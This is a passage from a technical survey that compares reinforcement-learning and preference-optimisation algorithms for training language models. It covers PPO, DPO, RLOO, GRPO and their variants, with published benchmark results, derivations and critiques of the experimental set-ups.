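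That conclusion depends on the zero in the table. A softmax gives every response some probability, and DPO's derivation assumes this. If such a policy π minimises DPO's loss, its implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), fits the comparisons exactly as well as π does, so it is one of the best-fitting reward models. The policy that maximises this reward under the KL penalty is π itself. PPO can therefore reach every policy that DPO can, and the two sets of policies are identical.

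For example, suppose the reference policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, β = 1, and 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂. DPO's loss is lowest whenever y₁ is four times as likely as y₂, so a policy with probabilities 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90 still minimizes it. PPO reaches the same policy if the reward model scores y₁ 1.39 points above y₂, as the data require, and y₃ 5.62 points above y₁, which no comparison rules out.

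The theorem only covers which solutions exist, though, not which one training reaches. If the policy starts to generate y₃, PPO samples it, scores it and applies a KL penalty. DPO never samples or scores it. In a test by Xu and colleagues with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

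### PPO against DPO on dialogue and code

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The new policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

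| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Tie | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO and DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |

GPT-4 judged responses to only 100 prompts. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. Human judges also favored PPO, and it scored highest on a separate reward model that was not used in training, with 0.718 against 0.678 for iterative DPO, 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the supervised model.

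The differences were much larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The table gives the share of test problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

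PPO beat the previous best system, the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode, which solved 16.4%. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote mostly meaningless snippets.

The reward in these experiments came from running the programs, so the results don't measure how well either method learns from human preferences. In PPO training, a program received 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the policy hadn't written. Both versions of DPO ended up worse than the model they started from, so the score of zero looks more like a failed run than the best DPO can do. PPO also needed a capable model. On APPS, another programming dataset, it clearly improved the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after PPO than after supervised training alone.

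The starting model affected DPO's results far more than PPO's. On APPS, the 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems when training started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from a model fine-tuned on the task. With PPO, it solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

Results on a safety dataset were similar. DPO produced safe responses 55% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, and 72% after further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses. PPO exceeded 99% from either starting model. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's rate to 81%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. But the iterative policy's answers were much less helpful, scoring −2.96, while PPO scored 4.47 starting from the same fine-tuned model.

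### What improved PPO

Many earlier comparisons may have used poorly configured PPO. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses, then added three changes one after another. The dialogue column gives the separate reward model's score. For each of three difficulty levels, the APPS columns give the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved with at least one of five programs.

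| Set-up | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO more than halved the supervised model's score on introductory APPS problems. Xu and colleagues say larger batches helped most, but advantage normalisation raised scores more at every difficulty level. Each row of the table includes the changes from earlier rows, so it doesn't show the effect of larger batches alone.

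The last change lets the reference model follow the policy slowly. After an update, its parameters become

θ_ref ← τ θ_ref + (1 − τ) θ

with τ close to 1. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves instead of how far it can go. That suits a task with reliable tests. With a learned reward, it would also let the policy drift further from the text that the reward model knows.

On dialogue, none of the changes made much difference. Basic PPO already scored well above DPO, so PPO's lead there doesn't depend on the changes.

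### The same data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and trained it with each method on five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used, and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The table gives the average score over benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The supervised model scored 56.8.

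| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Its largest average gains were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3). Models trained with PPO more often worked through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

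PPO's safety gain over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on average.

PPO also scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. It scored lower on four of the five datasets, by 8 points on Nectar, but higher on UltraFeedback. The methods barely differed on factual knowledge and instruction following.

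The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets using DPO alone, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points. Switching from DPO to PPO never gained more than 1.2 points. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and averaging them worked better than using a single overall score.

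PPO can also use unlabelled prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the policy's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. But extra mathematics and coding prompts didn't improve the overall average. When the researchers added such prompts to PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below both DPO's 64.1 and the supervised model's 61.3.

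### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Because only the gap between the log-ratios counts, DPO's loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.2 each, and all other responses share the remaining 0.6. With β = 0.1, these two policies have the same loss:

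| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −2 | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.027 | 0.429 |
| −1, −4 | 0.554 | 0.074 | 0.004 | 0.923 |

In the second case, the chosen response has lost almost two-thirds of its probability. That probability has moved to responses that nobody compared, and the loss doesn't measure whether they are good.

This happens in practice. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the probability of the chosen responses while training with IPO, the variant that aims for a fixed gap. That probability fell in every experiment, and fell most when the policy trained on a fixed dataset. The policies still improved, so they must have shifted probability to responses outside the data.

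Displacement is therefore not always harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains why some of it is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses is then roughly

E[ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) ] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

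which can't be positive. It starts at zero and falls as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model, in whatever direction. In the paper's experiments, quality first rose as this average fell, then declined once it had fallen too far.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The same experiments showed that DPO over-optimises much as PPO does. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. They tried seven values of β for each and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell.

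With a small β, which allows a large KL divergence, most runs peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data and then declined. Training for even one full pass can therefore overshoot the peak. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The decline in summary quality was hard to detect from the training logs, because neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs was closely related to quality. Penalising length didn't prevent the decline. Developers who use DPO therefore need an outside judge to decide when to stop training, as they do with PPO.

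### Do fresh samples help because they cover more ground?

An offline method trains on a fixed dataset, while an online method trains on responses the current policy has just generated. PPO is online and DPO is normally offline, but they also use different losses. To isolate the effect of sampling, Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large "gold" model. They then used a smaller model, trained on the gold model's labels, to judge the online policy's responses.

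Online training reached higher peak performance than offline training on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Tuning doesn't explain this, because the researchers tried many settings offline and only one online. They did not equalise compute, and online training uses more.

The online policy sees a wider range of responses, which could explain its advantage. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from the online run and training a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling them keeps the coverage the same, but the pairs no longer match what the policy would write at that point in training. Most of the advantage disappeared when the pairs were in random order, except on Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the match needn't be exact.

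Better responses didn't help either. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, which was very good, offline training barely improved on the supervised model. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model, where training started. An offline policy seems to learn most from responses it might have generated itself.

Coverage may still matter in other settings. With a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data came closer to the online results on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and the original fixed dataset also shrank, but more slowly.

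### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

It is puzzling that fresh samples help, because they contain no new human judgements, and the reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons as DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and training against a reward model produce the same policy if the reward model and policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This agrees with the corrected version of the three-response example.

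Yet the routes led to different results in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise, using DPO's loss in both cases. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest were paired. Everything else, including the starting model and number of updates, stayed the same. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across various dataset sizes.

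Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. Suppose a good answer is one that ends in the right number. A reward model only has to check the ending, but a policy has to choose an opening that is likely to lead there. When the reward model learns a simple rule, training against it restricts the search to policies that are good under simple rules, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

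Some of their evidence supports this. Given the same data, an ordinary reward model predicted human choices better than one built from a policy's log-probabilities, as in DPO. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized ones. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples merely make the optimisation easier.

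They then tried two tasks on which checking should be no easier than writing. Online DPO gained at most about one point when summaries had only two words, and nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary.

The results of both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model can't easily predict overlap with a summary it has never been given, so its labels may have been too inaccurate to help.

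Another theory is that offline methods need broader data because they can't properly keep the policy near the reference model on responses outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, estimated from the policy's own samples, didn't close the gap completely.

### When the networks can't represent the answer

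Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the networks can represent the right answer. They compare DPO with two-stage RLHF, the usual route through a reward model. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the outcome depends on which network falls short:

| What the networks can represent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | The methods tie |
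| The true reward only | Two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| The best policy only | DPO does at least as well as two-stage RLHF |
| Neither | Either method can win |

If only the policy is too weak, two-stage RLHF still learns the correct reward and finds the best policy available. DPO instead finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict people's choices, which may not earn the highest reward. Fresh samples don't necessarily fix this. If only the reward model is too weak, two-stage RLHF trains the policy on an inaccurate reward, while DPO avoids this problem.

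Small experiments with GPT-2 fit these predictions. Freezing half of the policy's layers favoured RLHF, and weakening the reward model favoured online DPO. Shi and colleagues also cite the original DPO paper as a case where PPO lost to DPO because of a weak reward model, but in that paper DPO beat even the version of PPO trained on the true reward.

With limited data, Shi and colleagues support the idea that rewards are easier to learn. In a task with two-token responses, they suppose that only k of d features affect the reward. The squared error then shrinks in proportion to

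- k log d / n for a reward model that exploits this simplicity
- d / n for DPO

where n is the number of comparisons. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the first numerator is about 69 and the second is 1,000, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data, ignoring constant factors. DPO can't exploit the simplicity because its policy must also predict how each first token will affect what follows, and that depends on all the features.

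However, this reward model requires an impractical search over sets of features. For a version that computers can fit efficiently, the proven bound is only √(k log d / n). DPO's lower bound applies once n exceeds roughly d², and by then the efficient version's bound is no better. The proof therefore shows that a gap can exist, but not that it exists for ordinary reward models. The GPT-2 experiments provide more direct evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and the difference was larger with less data.

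### How far online and iterative DPO close the gap

These experiments suggest that much of DPO's disadvantage comes from its fixed data, not its loss. Tang and colleagues note that regularly refreshing an offline method's data effectively makes it an online method. Iterative DPO lost to PPO by only 36 to 28 on dialogue, with 36 ties. In the safety test, its answers were as safe as PPO's but less helpful. On programming problems, it did worse than supervised training.

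The programming failures may be partly due to how the pairs were chosen. On APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, and when none was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. On hard problems, many of the chosen programs were therefore unlike anything the model would write, and Tang and colleagues found that this kind of data worked poorly. PPO, by contrast, learned only from the model's own programs.

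Online DPO can also fall behind RLHF when the rewards are large. Shi and colleagues gave both methods a perfect reward model and multiplied its scores by 0.4, 1 or 4. RLHF's advantage grew with the scale. Their theory predicts this because DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective well only when the differences in reward are small or the policy already fits them well.

Plain DPO does about as well as PPO in several cases. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, the two were nearly equal on HH-RLHF, and on factual knowledge and instruction following. DPO is also a reasonable choice when the responses being compared are close to the starting model's own, or when there is no good reward model. For a team with a fixed budget, better preference data may well help more than switching to PPO.

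## Is the critic worth its cost?

A critic is worth training when each update has few responses to learn from. When developers can generate hundreds or thousands of responses per update, the average score of several responses to the same prompt usually works about as well. Critic-free methods use this average instead of a critic, so they don't train the second large network that PPO needs. Unlike DPO, they still generate and score new responses.

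Removing the critic saves a lot of memory. In the earlier example, where the policy and critic each have 7 billion parameters, the critic takes up 70 GB of the 168 GB that PPO needs, not counting gradients.

### Why a pretrained model may not need PPO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF mostly lacks the problem PPO was designed to solve. In games and robotics, the policy usually starts from random weights, and a few large, noisy updates can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradients should be less noisy. Using a critic to reduce that noise is then not worth the bias it adds. The model also receives only one reward per response, so the researchers see no need to estimate the value of unfinished text.

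One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data with different values of λ, which sets how much PPO's advantages rely on the critic. Reward rose as the advantages relied less on the critic, and it was highest at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, because clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

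Their preferred method is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an estimator that Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019. The policy writes k responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

gradient = (1/k) Σ_i [ R_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j ] ∇log π(y_i | x)

R is the reward after the KL penalty. Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays correct on average.

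Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation and dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset. Both Pythia models have 6.9 billion parameters.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
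| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, critic as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The third and fourth rows are the most useful for judging the critic, because neither method uses clipping or λ below 1. A running average of past rewards did at least as well as a trained network.

PPO's scores are less informative. In the dialogue experiment with Llama, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt and 104.4 for DPO. Such short responses probably mean that PPO's training went wrong, and Xu and colleagues later got PPO to beat DPO on dialogues from the same source. The experiment shows that simple methods can work well, but not that they beat a well-tuned PPO by 30 points.

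RLOO also beat RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of k responses and discards the rest. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO with two responses per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four, since RLOO also learns from the bad responses. Adding noise to the rewards hurt RAFT much more than RLOO, because noise can change which response scores highest.

### GRPO

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of G responses. GRPO then computes one advantage for each response,

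A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / SD(r)

and maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β K3_{i,t} ]

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the response and K3 is the KL estimate described earlier.

| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Critic's prediction at each token | Average of the other responses | Average of the group |
| Advantage within a response | Varies by token | Same throughout | Same throughout |
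| Ratio and clipping | Yes | No | Yes |
| KL penalty | In the reward | In the reward | In the loss |

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in the first response gets +1, even those in a mistake that the policy later corrected. RLOO compares each response with the other three, which gives advantages of +0.67 and −0.67. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages would be ±0.5, which differ from RLOO's only by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group.

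If all four responses earn 1, or all earn 0, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. With a success rate p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

The figures for 90% and 99% are the same as for 10% and 1%. A run therefore wastes much of its generation on prompts that are too easy or too hard. DAPO discards groups in which every response gets the same score and samples more prompts to replace them. Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie exactly, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. If two responses score 2.00 and 2.01, their advantages become −1 and +1.

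GRPO was used early on with a learned reward model, not just automatic checks. DeepSeek used one to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses per question. The trained model solved 88.2% of problems on GSM8K and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. DeepSeek made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1, clipping had no effect, and GRPO was effectively REINFORCE with a group baseline and a KL term.

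### How verifiable rewards made GRPO popular

GRPO became widely known in January 2025 through DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning training relied on checking final answers. Checking an answer takes almost no compute, so most of the compute for a large group goes to generating the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the KL penalty, and with it the reference model, because the policy has no learned reward model to exploit. For the 7-billion-parameter example, removing the critic, reward model and reference model reduces memory use from 168 GB to 70 GB.

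Such training can seem to improve a model more than it does. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 33.1% when given only the question, but 7.9% with the prompt format used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training with that format on suitable questions raised the score to roughly 40%. Most of the apparent 32-point gain therefore only made up for the unsuitable format.

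### Objections to GRPO's two divisions

Liu and colleagues object to dividing each response's loss by its length. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, while each token in the long one gets −0.001. The policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. For correct answers the effect is reversed, so training favours short ones.

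Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") divides by a constant instead of response length and also drops the standard deviation. The researchers compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed similar. Longer responses are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason more carefully. The researchers found the same division by length in five open-source PPO implementations, so switching from GRPO to one of these wouldn't remove the bias.

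Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), which is small when a question is very easy or very hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a proof that, with large groups and no clipping, GRPO is equivalent to RLOO with p replaced by

2 arcsin √p

Raising a success rate from 89% to 99% adds 0.48 to this objective, while raising one from 50% to 60% adds 0.20. Plain RLOO weights the two improvements equally. Extra weight on hard questions may be useful, but GRPO gives the same extra weight to questions the policy has nearly mastered. The choice may matter little in practice, since *Magistral* found no significant difference between ways of normalising advantages.

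*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a bias that remains with or without this division. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time and writes four responses, groups with no correct response provide no training signal, and the remaining groups have an average success rate of 29%. Their baseline is therefore too high, so GRPO underrates correct answers to hard questions. Without division by the standard deviation, however, this bias doesn't change the average update, because the excluded groups would have contributed zero anyway.

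### GSPO and CISPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to the probability ratio instead. The reward applies to a whole response, but GRPO corrects for changes in the policy token by token. They argue that this adds noise, which builds up over long responses and can cause irreversible collapse. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per response:

s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

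GSPO gives each response a single ratio, s, which is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, then s = 1.08^(1/4) ≈ 1.019. With a positive advantage and ε = 0.2, GRPO would drop only the first token from the update, whereas GSPO keeps or drops the whole response. Because averaging brings s so close to 1, Zheng and colleagues set its limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004, so GSPO would drop this response.

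GSPO was especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response, so token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO had to replay the old choice of experts to train properly, but GSPO did not. GSPO also learned faster than GRPO, even though it dropped about 100 times as many tokens.

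The reason for this success is less certain. Raising the ratio to the power 1/|y| keeps it stable, but the ratio then no longer exactly corrects for off-policy samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on the same Qwen3 model with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from its clipping.

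CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps token ratios but caps each token's weight without removing its gradient. If a good token has a ratio of 1.5 and the upper limit is 1.2, PPO and GRPO give it no gradient, whereas CISPO gives it a weight of 1.2 and continues to make it more likely. This helps the policy learn rare tokens, which ordinary clipping affects most. But the cap doesn't stop the probability from rising further, so stability depends more on the learning rate and the number of updates per batch.

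### What a better critic can add

All the critic-free methods above give every token in a response the same advantage, whereas a good critic can identify where a solution went wrong. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, shows the benefit of locating errors this way, but without a learned critic. It generates several new endings from each of several intermediate points in a solution and uses their average reward as the value of that point. If seven of nine endings generated from before a step succeed, and two of nine generated from after it succeed, the step's advantage is −0.56.

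Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that PPO's learned critics were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematics problems. VinePPO outperformed PPO with fewer updates, though it had to generate the extra endings. Better credit assignment clearly helped in these experiments, but PPO's critics weren't providing it.

Researchers at ByteDance tried to fix the critic instead. They attributed PPO's collapse in long reasoning partly to the critic's poor starting weights and partly to λ. With λ = 0.95 and a 1,000-token response, the final error has a weight of only about 10^−22 in the estimate for the first token. Their method, VC-PPO, trains the critic before the policy and uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy.

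VAPO, from the same group, also adjusts the policy's λ to the response length H:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

With α = 0.5, λ is 0.998 for a 1,000-token response, and the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.14. That weight stays roughly the same for longer responses. VAPO scored about 60% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with DAPO's 50% from the same base model. VAPO also included several of DAPO's changes, so the critic was only one part of the method.

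Open-Reasoner-Zero succeeded with a much plainer version of PPO, using λ = 1, a simple correctness reward and no KL penalty. It reports better results, in a tenth of the steps, than DeepSeek got when it applied R1-Zero training to the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The choice of λ fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding on dialogue, and the result shows that PPO can still work for long reasoning.

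A critic can also replace the answer check. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues froze a trained critic and used its predictions as the reward. Continuous predictions led to higher accuracy than PPO rewarded for correct answers. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 lost that gain but made training stable, and accuracy still matched PPO's. The experiments covered only mathematics and 4-billion-parameter models.

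### Batch size decides many comparisons

A small comparison in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found almost no difference between PPO and GRPO, which scored 0.567 and 0.575 after 250 steps on an arithmetic puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such results vary. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, the better method often depended on the number of responses per update.

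They describe a gradient estimate by its alignment c, which measures how closely its average direction matches the true gradient, and its noise scale ν. For a batch of B responses, the expected match with the true direction is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where 1 is a perfect match. A biased critic lowers c, while dropping the critic usually raises ν. Suppose that PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 400. With these invented values:

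| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 631 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

A larger batch averages out noise but not bias. In simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure the true gradient closely, the formula predicted the match well. Noise grew with task length, so GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks.

The language-model results followed the same pattern:

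| Task and model | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (4 and 16 responses) | GRPO ahead or level (1,024 and 4,096) |
| Computer tasks in a terminal, Qwen3.5-4B | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512) | Level (2,048) |

In mathematics, GRPO overtook only the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. Versions with a higher λ ended level with it.

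Computing use followed a similar pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, and used about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less computing. Agents may take dozens of turns to finish a task, so generating responses takes a lot of computing, and a critic can be worth the extra computing it needs.

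These critics had an unusual advantage, however, because Wei and colleagues trained them before training the policy and showed them information the policy could not see, such as reference answers or the tests used for grading. In preference training, there is rarely a correct answer to show the critic. The terminal results also come from one training run per setting.

### Seventeen algorithms on preference data

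The broadest comparison of preference-training algorithms is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly from Google, say they compared seventeen algorithms, although their results table lists eighteen. They started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and gave each algorithm the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings. The project took over 3,500 runs.

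The table shows some of the win rates against the supervised model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with fresh responses | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several responses | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |

The actor-critic entry, which cites Mnih and colleagues' A3C paper, scored about the same as PPO, and both scored lower than GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline. This result, from a larger search and a different family of models, agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' results.

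The ranking is still approximate. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. Sampling error could easily explain GRPO's lead over DPO on summaries, but not its lead over PPO. They tuned PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature, but not λ or the amount of critic training, which matter most for whether a critic helps. Some policies also collapsed into repeating a word fragment, despite high rewards.

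### What developers report using

Public reports from late 2025 mostly describe critic-free training for reasoning, although many of the methods are no longer plain GRPO. Alibaba's Qwen team says it used GSPO for the Qwen3 models it released in mid-2025. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2's training drops responses that have become too unlikely under the current policy. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI replaced the clipped objective with a squared-error loss but still used a group average as the baseline. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect ignored tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the training and generation software.

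Developers differ more in how they handle preferences. The Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with DPO on preference pairs, then with critic-free reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek combined the two kinds of training for V3.2 in a single GRPO stage, with automatic checks for reasoning and a generative reward model for general requests. Readers therefore can't tell from "used GRPO" alone whether a model's rewards came from correct answers, learned judgements or both.

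OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their leading models. Their public reports generally mention reinforcement learning, and sometimes the kinds of feedback used, but not the algorithm or whether it has a critic. The shift away from critics is therefore well documented only for models whose developers publish their methods.

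## Why has asynchronous training returned for language models?

A synchronous system can't start the next update until the longest response in the batch is finished. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by having some GPUs generate responses continuously while others train the policy. This brings back A3C's idea of workers that don't wait for one another, along with the problem of staleness. By the time the policy trains on a response, it may be several updates ahead of the version that generated the response.

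### Waiting for the longest response

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system at the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generation takes 50% to 80% of a training step. On mathematics problems, and in the company's own training, the 99th-percentile response length was more than ten times the median.

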